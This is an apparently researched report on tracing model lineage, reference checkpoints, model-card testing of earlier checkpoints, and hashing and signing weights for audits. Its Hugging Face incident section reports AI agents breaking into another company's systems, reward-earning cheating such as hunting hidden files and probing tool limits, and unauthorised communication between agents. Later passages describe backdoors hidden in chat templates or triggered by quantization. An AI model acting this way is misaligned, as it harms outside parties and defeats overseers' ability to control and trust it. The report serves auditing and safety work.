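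The review doesn't name a reference model for either GPT-5.4 model or suggest that OpenAI had lost one. Since the company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, it presumably still had the checkpoints needed for that run.

Anthropic had made a similar error. A technical fault gave the code that calculates rewards access to chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. Anthropic says the same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic reports it only for Mythos Preview.

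According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier fault had already affected a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The later fault then went unnoticed for a long time. Checking only Opus 4.6's descendants would not have found every affected model, because the fault was in how Anthropic calculated rewards and could affect any model trained the same way.

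In a footnote, Anthropic traces one influence back through several generations of models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, the company used supervised learning on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned in the same way from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. This chain runs through training data, so it would exist even if each model had started from fresh weights. Anthropic doesn't name the models in the chain, and it doesn't connect the inherited influence or the grading error to a reference model.

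### The Hugging Face incident

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that the company never intended to release. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research staff member on contract examined the incident separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. It calls the same model HPIM and estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol powered most or all of the rest.

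To find where the behaviour began, OpenAI ran monitors over the chains of thought, actions and answers from past training. It found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the available tools, became more common during "a training run that contributed to IM1". Some of this behaviour earned reward. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose during such a run, although OpenAI's longer technical report adds that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat.

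The cheating earned reward, grew more common and later appeared in an incident, which makes the reward a plausible cause to investigate. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to repeat the run without rewarding the cheating and see whether the resulting model behaved better. Its summary describes no such experiment, and OpenAI is suitably cautious in claiming only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to IM1's tendency to use similar techniques.

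The phrase "contributed to" does not specify how the run and the model were related. The run may have produced IM1's starting checkpoint, which is perhaps the most natural reading. It could also have produced a teacher for distillation, text for later training or a reference model. Which other models were exposed depends on that relationship. If the fault passed through a starting checkpoint, the investigator should look at other models trained from that checkpoint. If it passed through text, the investigator should look at models trained on the same text, whatever weights they started from.

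OpenAI's disclosures about model ancestry are fairly general. IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other capabilities. A different internal model was involved in related activity on July 19. According to the OpenAI technical report, that model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but had different post-training (the stages after pretraining). "Family" may mean that the two shared a base model, but an outsider can't tell which checkpoint they shared or whether any post-training took place before they diverged.

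The response to the incident shows why a company needs a complete list of related checkpoints. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving IM1's family had stopped and that they had locked down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and inference for IM1 and models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI doesn't say why the first search missed this checkpoint. It may have been missing from a lineage record, or the record may have been complete and the list of running jobs wrong.

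METR's investigation could not fill the gaps in the account of training. Over six days at OpenAI, the researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They also could not run IM1, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. Locking the model away was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of test METR recommends. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model. METR did not examine whether IM1 might have influenced production models indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

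Neither OpenAI's summary nor the technical report's discussion of causes identifies a reference model or attributes the failure to an unrecorded one. Neither document specifies whether the contributing runs used a KL penalty. If the penalty's coefficient β was zero in those runs, as it is in much current reinforcement learning, there was no reference model to record.

### Traits that pass through generated data

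Experiments by Cloud and colleagues, first reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, suggest that an investigator cannot always rule out inheritance through training data by reading the data. They called the effect subliminal learning. In one example, the researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tune another copy of the same original model, the student, on the filtered lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

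The original experiments found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the general result for Qwen2.5-7B. Some numbers differed, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes.

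Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a shared starting point. A simplified version takes only a few steps. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\Delta_T$, where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\Delta_T$ is a small change. On some set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If the student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

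$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is a positive step size. The product can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and this guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps and does not predict which traits will pass to the student.

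Later studies disagree about how much the teacher and student models must have in common. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions and found that this could pass on skill at counting letters. With one type of adapter, a student built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the base model. A Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B student did not improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

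*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the main contrary evidence. In its experiments with base models, subliminal learning did not require the teacher and student to share initial weights, pretraining data, data order, model size or architecture. The two results can both be right if transfer between unrelated models is possible but weaker and less reliable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, adding a trait's characteristic direction to a model's activations helped the model predict the generated text most reliably when the direction and the text came from the same model.

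An investigator should first check models that share the failed model's base, but should not assume that models from other bases are safe. The inherited trait may also differ slightly from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that student models often became more likely to express related traits as well as the teacher's own trait. Searching a later model only for an earlier model's exact fault could therefore miss a close variant.

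The training method also affects whether a student picks up its teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argued that this effect comes from LoRA adapters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reject that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type of training. Students with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. But full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference when the researchers used far more data. They conclude that restricting how a model can change, by whatever means, tends to strengthen the transfer.

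This applies to one experiment with a reference model, in which Feng and colleagues used DPO on answer pairs selected from an existing dataset. They kept the pairs where instructing the teacher to adopt a bias made it favour the preferred answer more strongly, so the bias affected which pairs they chose and no model had to write new text. The student did not acquire the bias when β was small, and raising β strengthened the bias.

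In this experiment, the bias came from the selected pairs. An investigator who saw it grow with β might wrongly blame the reference checkpoint, because a higher β holds the model closer to that checkpoint. Testing the reference checkpoint would distinguish the two explanations, but the investigator would need to know which checkpoint it was. The number-sequence experiments used ordinary supervised training, so they had no reference checkpoint to record.

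## Model cards that test a different checkpoint or omit the base model

Safety testing can take weeks, and a developer may keep training the model in the meantime, so the results in a model card can come from an earlier checkpoint than the one users get. This happened with o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2024. In 2026, readers also found that two companies had released models without making clear that they had built them on Chinese open weights, and suspected a third of doing the same.

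### When a result carries over

Suppose a developer tests checkpoint T, trains further and releases checkpoint R. Anyone who treats T's results as R's is usually assuming that the two share a base model, that little training separates them, and that this training didn't change the behaviour the test measures. Only the third assumption is strictly necessary, and the first two are reasons to believe it when nobody has tested R.

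| Premise | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Training records that lead from both checkpoints to the same weights | Models from one base can behave in opposite ways |
| Small later training | The data, the number of steps and the KL divergence of R from T | A small average change can include a large change in a rare behaviour |
| No change in the tested behaviour | The same test, or part of it, run on both checkpoints | Rare failures take very many attempts to measure |

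Testing one checkpoint may reveal little about another, even if both came from the same base model. When OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks, it also examines "pre-mitigation" versions of its models, which it doesn't release. In the system card (its name for a long model card) for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) explains that it trains these versions to be helpful even when a request would lead to an unsafe answer. The pre-mitigation and launched versions of o3-mini presumably came from the same base model, but a refusal test on the first would be useless for judging the second. The evidence is better if R started from T itself, because then only the last stretch of training separates them.

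A developer could measure how much the model changed between T and R by computing the KL divergence of R from T. If the final stage penalised drift from T, the training log already contains a KL divergence from T, although it was measured on training prompts and not on dangerous requests. If the penalty used an older checkpoint as its anchor, the logged divergence is from that checkpoint instead.

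Even the right figure does not rule out rare failures. If the KL divergence of R from T is 0.01 nats on dangerous requests, the rate of harmful answers could still rise from 0.14% in T to about 0.94% in R.

Running the test again on R is the most direct check. It takes few requests when the change is large, but many when the failure is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that harmful answers had doubled from 0.14% to 0.28%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would have to send each checkpoint about 17,000 dangerous requests. Red teaming, in which people try by hand to make a model misbehave, is hard to repeat on anything like that scale, which is probably why developers carry over red-teaming results more readily than automated ones.

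If later training made the model more capable, a finding that T could do something dangerous is still good evidence about R, but a finding that T couldn't do it is weaker evidence.

### The o1 card

OpenAI (2024) published the o1 system card on 5 December, the day it released the model. Early in the card, the company warned that figures for the production model "may vary slightly". On page 15, it described the model in its Preparedness evaluations as "near-final". These evaluations cover catastrophic risks from cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also reported that METR had tested "an earlier checkpoint" and that outside red teamers had used various snapshots between October and early December.

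Few readers would have connected those remarks. Many of the Preparedness scores were no better than those of o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September. On hacking challenges, for example, the model labelled o1 did worse than o1-preview at every level.

| Hacking challenges solved | o1-preview | "o1" in the card |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| University | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% |

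The analyst Dylan Patel concluded that the released o1 was worse than the preview in many ways. He guessed that OpenAI had stored the weights at too low a precision or cut the model's thinking time. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that some of the benchmarks had not used the release version. He wrote that the tested checkpoint was worse at following instructions and that the actual o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He added that the Preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that a model wasn't dangerous than to show off what it could do.

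Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and drew a harsher conclusion. He had written a first draft of his review before he realised that the scores didn't describe the released model. In his view, OpenAI had failed to communicate what it had tested, and had potentially failed to run many of the tests meant to show that the released model was safe. He also thought the scores were too low to be a serious measure of even the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI described its evaluations as a lower bound on risk, and Mowshowitz objected that a release decision needs an upper bound. He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive reply two days later.

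On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added an explanation to the card that named two checkpoints and stated which tests were run on each.

| Tests | Checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias | o1-dec5-release |
| Chain-of-thought safety | o1-dec5-release |
| Multilingual performance | o1-dec5-release |
| External red teaming | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Preparedness evaluations | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

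This partly answers Mowshowitz, who had wrongly assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests also were not run on the released model. He had also guessed that METR tested the final o1, although the original card stated otherwise. But he was right that the Preparedness evaluations, which bore most directly on catastrophic risk, were not run on the released model.

The new list isn't fully accurate either. It assigns the chain-of-thought safety tests to the December release, but the section on those tests in the same updated card describes a monitor that looked for deception in about 100,000 answers from o1-preview. OpenAI gives the result as 0.17% of "o1's responses". For external red teaming, the list names a single near-final checkpoint, although according to the first version of the card the testers used several snapshots. An auditor who wanted to repeat the red teaming would need to know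 which snapshot each tester had.

OpenAI determined that the older results still applied to the release because, it said, the base model was the same and the later changes were "incremental post-training improvements", such as better format following and instruction following.

OpenAI had already given a reason to doubt the third. In the original card, it attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. The training that came after the tests improved instruction following, so by OpenAI's account it probably raised the model's hacking score, which makes a finding of low risk less reliable.

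The rating may still have been right. OpenAI also rated o1-preview low risk for cybersecurity, so a release that only matched the preview would have kept the same rating. Its framework also allowed the release of any model rated medium or below, so a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity or autonomy would not have stopped the launch. An underestimate would have mattered most for persuasion and CBRN threats, because o1 was already rated medium for both and one step up in either would have blocked deployment.

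METR's result supports the same conclusion. The checkpoint it tested, using software adapted to the model, performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the available tools correctly. A later checkpoint that followed formats and instructions better might well have avoided some of them.

Repeating the automated tests that take less effort to run on the released model would have given the best evidence. OpenAI mentions "a final sweep before model launch", but the Preparedness results in the card come from the near-final checkpoint, and the explanation added later does not compare that checkpoint with the released one. OpenAI may have had a comparison internally.

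OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December, two days before it added the explanation that let readers match results to checkpoints. A footnote excludes the improved model from the card. Mowshowitz had also asked about o1 pro, which launched alongside o1, but the list of two checkpoints doesn't mention it.

### What changed with o3-mini

OpenAI handled the same problem better in the o3-mini card, which it published at launch on 31 January 2025. A section near the start names both the near-final and the launched checkpoint. Only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint. All other results, including those from the automated Preparedness tests that had caused the confusion over o1, are for the launched model.

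OpenAI justifies carrying over the remaining results as it did for o1, by saying that the base model is the same and the later training was small. But it claims only that its *risk recommendations* based on those tests remain valid for the release. A recommendation such as "medium risk" can remain valid even if the later training changes the score behind it.

Individual figures can still be attributed to the wrong checkpoint. Outside testers tried to jailbreak the near-final checkpoint in a public contest that began on 4 January, and 3.6% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1. In another comparison, red teamers judged the near-final checkpoint about as safe as o1. The text identifies the checkpoint in both cases, but the table of red-teaming results labels it "o3-mini", the name that the card otherwise uses only for the launched model. Anyone who copies the table without the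 paragraph above it will attribute the result to the launched model.

The card also contains some of the best evidence on how far later training can change a safety score. For two cards, OpenAI ran the same tests of whether a model obeys the right instructions when instructions conflict, and both times it included GPT-4o, an older model, for comparison. Between the two cards, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

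| Test (higher is better) | GPT-4o in the o1 card | GPT-4o in the o3-mini card |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Maths tutor keeps the answer secret, told by system message | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Maths tutor keeps the answer secret, told by developer message | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Keeps a phrase secret, told by developer message | 0.82 | 0.73 |

In about two months, one safety score nearly doubled and another fell, though the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI doesn't state how much training this took or whether the base model changed, so the change may have been much larger than the one between o1's two checkpoints. But both changes concerned instruction following, so a developer who trains a model to follow instructions better shouldn't assume that its earlier safety scores still hold.

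The two cards are less informative about where the models came from. In the sections on training and on the scope of testing, OpenAI states that each pair of checkpoints had the same base model, but it doesn't name that model or identify a reference model. An outsider therefore has to take the shared base on trust. If the late training used a KL penalty, the outsider also can't tell whether the penalty held the model close to the tested checkpoint or to an older one. Both cards date from the winter of 2024–25 and come from one company, so they are weak evidence about what other developers disclose, or what OpenAI discloses now.

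### Composer 2, Rakuten AI 3.0 and HUMAIN M3

When a company builds on another company's weights, the base model's developer may have published safety tests. Users may want to know whether those results still apply to the new model, but they can't find out without knowing which base model was used.

Cursor, which makes programming tools, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Developers found the internal identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in its API responses. *中国模型，全球底座* ("Chinese models, global foundation"), a 2026 article in the Chinese trade publication 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that Cursor acknowledged only after this discovery that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had used the model through a licensed arrangement with Fireworks AI. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was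 the foundation.

The dispute was about the model's origin. Cursor had permission to use the weights, and Huxiu reported no safety claim that the disclosure undermined. The identifier is unusually helpful evidence of lineage, but it is incomplete. It includes the model family's name, and "rl" and "0317" probably stand for reinforcement learning and 17 March. It doesn't show which state of Kimi K2.5 the training started from, whether Cursor trained it further before that run, or whether the run had a reference model.

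Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, announced Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, describing it as the largest high-performance AI model in Japan. The model was part of GENIAC, a government-backed programme to develop Japanese AI. Huxiu reports that developers noticed within hours that its configuration file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released its model under the MIT licence, but Rakuten had removed the licence file and put its own release under Apache 2.0. After criticism, Rakuten added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

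This case affected a licence claim as well as a claim of origin, because the MIT licence lets people use and modify the work freely but requires them to keep the copyright notice. Again, the report describes no safety claim. The configuration file alone was limited evidence of origin, because the model type specifies only the architecture, and a company could train new weights from scratch with DeepSeek's architecture. Rakuten's notice makes it much more likely that the weights came from DeepSeek too. But several DeepSeek models, including V3 and the reasoning model R1, share that architecture and were trained differently, so safety results for one wouldn't automatically apply to a model built on another.

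It isn't clear that HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, hid anything about its Arabic-language model humain-m3. According to Huxiu, the company first presented the model on 2 September 2026 as "100%" Saudi. *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the claim to a Saudi social media user. Both give much the same account of what followed. Readers noticed that the model had 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token, exactly like M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. The person who had posted the claim then confirmed that MiniMax M3 was the base.

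HUMAIN disclosed the model's origin at the official launch. The headline of its 3 September press release (HUMAIN, 2026) described the model as "Developed by MiniMax". The announcement carried by GDN Online said that HUMAIN had commissioned the model, that MiniMax had delivered it, and that it was "built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage". The company's own statement is better evidence than either retelling, so the fairest reading is that somebody made a false claim of origin on social media and HUMAIN's formal announcement didn't repeat it.

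HUMAIN's disclosure is enough to show that safety results for MiniMax M3 shouldn't be applied to humain-m3. The announcement describes substantial further pretraining, on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻, says humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic benchmarks in HUMAIN's tests, 9.03 points above its base model. Those figures measure capability, not safety, but a refusal test of the original model in English or Chinese would be poor evidence about a model with that much new Arabic training.

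Results for the first version of humain-m3 may not carry over to the next one either. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* reports that HUMAIN launched the model as a research preview and planned to publish the weights after finishing safety alignment and fine-tuning. Safety alignment is supposed to change how a model answers dangerous requests, so the third premise would fail by design. If that training uses a reference model, "the MiniMax-M3 lineage" could mean the original M3, the version after Arabic pretraining, or any version fine-tuned after that. Because MiniMax delivered the model, MiniMax rather than HUMAIN may hold some of the records that would identify the right one.

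Naming the base model doesn't always identify the starting weights. Singapore's national AI programme named its Southeast Asian language model, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, after its base, which Huxiu identifies as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba has released no pretrained-only version at that size, according to AI2's report on Olmo 3. Unless Alibaba supplied unpublished weights, the Singapore team must have started from a model that was already post-trained. The "base" would then include Alibaba's alignment work, along with whatever reference models Alibaba used.

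The three disputes bear on safety indirectly. Until the identifier came to light, users of Composer 2 could not have known to check it for faults found in Kimi K2.5. None of the disputes shows that an undisclosed base made a model unsafe or a safety test wrong.

### The EU code's rule on similar models

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a provider to rely on an earlier model, within limits. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, is for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. For each risk separately, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", which is a model whose risks the provider already has grounds to consider acceptable. The term is unrelated to the reference model in a KL penalty.

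The earlier model qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter appeared, or if it passed the code's full risk assessment and the provider sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The provider may do without independent external evaluators for the risk if three further conditions are also met. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light but up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, no known difference between the models could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

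These conditions mainly concern behaviour, and none of them requires a shared base model, so two models with no common weights could meet them. The benchmark condition requires some evidence from the new model. OpenAI's published reasons for carrying over the o1 results included no such evidence.

The code postdates o1, but o1 shows where the rule on similar models would be hard to apply. A release that follows instructions better than the tested checkpoint may well score higher on dangerous-capability benchmarks, and the provider would then have to argue that the gain was minor. An unreleased near-final checkpoint would not normally have its own full assessment and report to the AI Office. A provider might answer that the rule doesn't apply because the two checkpoints are stages of one model, and the code expects assessment throughout a model's development.

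A company that starts from somebody else's open weights can run any benchmark on the original model, but it may know little about how the developer trained it. The code presumes that a provider knows enough about models it developed itself, but the company would have to show that it knows enough about a model it downloaded.

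## What a weight hash or signature establishes

A hash identifies a checkpoint more exactly than a repository name or a description such as "the SFT model", and anyone with the files can compute it. If the hash of an auditor's copy matches one in an old training record, the copy is byte-for-byte identical to the recorded checkpoint. But the match doesn't establish what the developer used the checkpoint for, which an auditor of a DPO run also needs to know.

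### Hashing a model stored in many files

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always produce the same hash, and changing one bit produces an unrelated one. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry* that it should also be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a given hash. The odds that two different files share a SHA-256 hash by accident are about 1 in $10^{77}$.

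Large models rarely fit in one file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing each file of a moderate or large model separately and listing the hashes in a manifest. This way, a computer can hash several files at once, and someone who needs only some of the files can check only those. Hashing the manifest gives a single root hash for the whole model.

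A program can also split a very large file into blocks, hash each block, and then hash the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If one block out of a million changes, the program can get the new root by rehashing that block and recomputing only about 20 other hashes.

Hashing takes little time compared with training. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint at two bytes per weight would take about a minute, assuming GPT2-XL's weights took up four bytes each. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a 100 GB model at several minutes.

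### What a signature adds

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash in a training record doesn't show who put it there, but a digital signature can. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program signs the manifest with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if the manifest was changed after signing.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. An OMS signature is a separate file with three layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The innermost layer is the manifest, written as a standard kind of statement about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature,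 and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs, such as a certificate.

Developers can sign with their own keys, but keys can leak. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the signer instead logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity. It also records the signing event, with a timestamp, in a public log that accepts additions but not changes. A verifier specifies the expected identity, checks the signature and log entry, and recomputes the file hashes.

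The current signature format is version 1.0. The software that implements it, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), came out on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest version in May 2026. Its package page lists it as alpha software, although the project called version 1.0 its first stable release. Sigstore's log software, Rekor, is now at version 2.

Adoption of model signing is limited. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face, and its *Granite trust, safety and security* gives instructions for verifying versions up to 4.2. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, Google's Kaggle model hub is adopting it too. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a preview feature.

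These companies sign models they publish. A DPO run's anchor checkpoint is often an internal file, so signing at publication would leave it out. CoSAI recommends signing each model as soon as training produces it, partly because an insider could alter it before publication. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. If a developer signed the SFT model when SFT ended and checked the signature when DPO began, the check would catch any change made in between.

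CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity from claims about its provenance and its properties. An OMS signature is an integrity claim that these files have these hashes. "This checkpoint was the reference model" is a provenance claim, because it describes an input to the process that produced another model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the contributor ralphbean argues that developers should sign provenance claims separately, so that they can add more later without invalidating the original signature. This is sensible, but someone could then delete a provenance claim and the model's own signature would still verify. Anyone who relies on the claim needs a rule that rejects models without it.

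### Same model, different hash

Two copies of a model can behave identically even if their hashes differ, and they can behave differently even if their weight hashes match. In the table below, a tensor is an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix.

| Change | Hashes of weight files | Hashes of tensors | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights split into different files | Change | Same | Same |
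| Weights saved at lower precision | Change | Change | Usually changes slightly |
| Weights saved at higher precision | Change | Change | Same, if the program calculates at the same precision as before |
| Lossless compression | Change until unpacked | Same once unpacked | Same once unpacked |
| Trained adapter merged in | Change | Change where the adapter altered the weights | Changes |
| Different tokenizer or chat template in a separate file | Same | Same | Can change greatly |

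Models are routinely split into several files. llama.cpp is a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and its *GGUF split Example* documents a tool that divides a model in the program's GGUF file format into files of a chosen size or merges them again. Splitting an archived checkpoint differently changes the file hashes but not the weights.

Lower precision usually has a small effect on behaviour, but it can have a large one. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) discusses attacks in which somebody prepares a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Many users run 4-bit copies that a third party made from the developer's weights, and the developer's signature doesn't cover those. Similarly, if the training program loads a reference model in 8-bit precision, the hash of the original file will match even though the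 program used rounded weights.

When an adapter hasn't been merged, the underlying model's files have the same hashes whether the adapter is on or off, but switching it changes the model's answers and may change which model serves as the DPO reference.

The same weights receive different input if the tokenizer or chat template changes. Liu and Tsai point to backdoors that attackers have placed in chat templates without changing the weights, which a hash of only the weights would miss. An OMS manifest can include the tokenizer, template and configuration, and changing any of them then makes verification fail. In Red Hat's demonstration, verification failed after a Granite model's configuration file was deleted. GGUF can store the tokenizer and template in the same file as the weights, and changing either one then alters the file hash but not the tensor hashes.

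### Hashing tensors instead of files

File hashes don't show how much of a model has changed. *TensorDex* (2026) notes, in discussing storage systems, that if two versions of a file differ by even one byte, file hashes don't show what the versions still share. Hashing each tensor separately shows which tensors are identical. *ZipLLM* (2025) does this within a file and across repositories so that it can store each identical tensor only once.

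With tensor hashes, an auditor can match weights even if the files were re-split or their metadata was edited. The auditor can also locate a real change. If fine-tuning altered only the last few layers, the hashes for all the earlier layers still match. Gan and Ghodsi's system can include a separate hash for each layer in the signed record for this reason. The record should also include each tensor's name, shape and number format, because the same bytes can represent different matrices depending on how a program reads them.

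llama.cpp has a tool for this, *llama-gguf-hash*, which can hash each tensor and all the tensor data together. Its default is a fast 64-bit checksum, which isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately creating a match, so an auditor should choose SHA-256 instead. The OMS software doesn't yet hash tensors. Version 1.1.1 supports only files and parts of files.

Even tensor hashes can differ between copies with identical weights. Liu and Tsai found a quantized tensor whose stored data differed between two types of processor, but only in blocks where every weight was zero. The format represents each weight as a code multiplied by a scale. The two processors had stored different codes in those blocks, but the scale was zero, so every weight was still zero.

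### Checking an anchor checkpoint two years later

Suppose a developer starts a DPO run in December 2026. The reference is checkpoint A, an 8-billion-parameter model stored in four weight files. Before loading A, a script hashes those files along with the tokenizer, configuration and chat template, lists the seven hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest through Sigstore. The developer keeps the manifest and signature with β and the rest of the minimum record.

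In December 2028, an auditor investigating the released model gets a folder labelled "SFT final" from the developer's archive. The auditor recomputes the seven hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If everything matches, the folder contains the same bytes that the script hashed in 2026, whatever its label or modification date.

The Sigstore log also shows that the signature existed in 2026, so the developer can't have made up the manifest after a later incident to pass off a safer checkpoint as the anchor. With an ordinary private key and no independent timestamp, the developer could have signed a new manifest in 2028 and dated it 2026. Even with the log, a dishonest developer could have signed several checkpoints in 2026 and later picked the most convenient one. Developers who don't want a public log to show when they sign internal checkpoints can run a private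 Sigstore log, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's own record of the dates.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. The weights may be wrong, or somebody may have split the files differently when archiving them. Tensor hashes in the original record would distinguish the two cases. If a checkpoint has been lost, the auditor can use its 32-byte root hash to prove that a copy found on an old disk or in a public repository is the right one, but can't reconstruct the checkpoint from the hash.

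The match doesn't prove that the DPO run used A as its reference. Suppose A consists of an underlying model and an SFT adapter, and the developer continued training that adapter with an older version of TRL that used the underlying model alone as the default reference. The script hashed both parts of A, and the hashes still match in 2028, but an auditor who assumed that the hashed files together made up the reference would be wrong.

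Verification software can also cause problems over two years. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 had to reproduce an early version's bugs so that existing signatures would still verify. It also fixed an error that made the command-line tool report success after a failed check. The auditor should record which version performed the check. Any standard SHA-256 program can repeat the hash comparison.

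### Tying the hash to the run

The easiest improvement is for the training program to hash the weights it has just loaded as the reference, and to write the hash and the weights' role to a signed log. This would catch accidents such as a wrong folder or an adapter switched off, provided the program hashes the weights it actually uses. It mostly adds the time that hashing takes. Gan and Ghodsi hash models in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), which was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. Hashing the weights in memory also prevents anyone from swapping the files between the check and their use.

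A signed log is still only the developer's claim. Under CoSAI's approach, people decide whose claims to trust and reduce that trust if a claim proves false. If the log includes some of the reference model's log-probabilities, an auditor can check A against them, as with cached probabilities, but a developer willing to invent a log could invent those numbers too.

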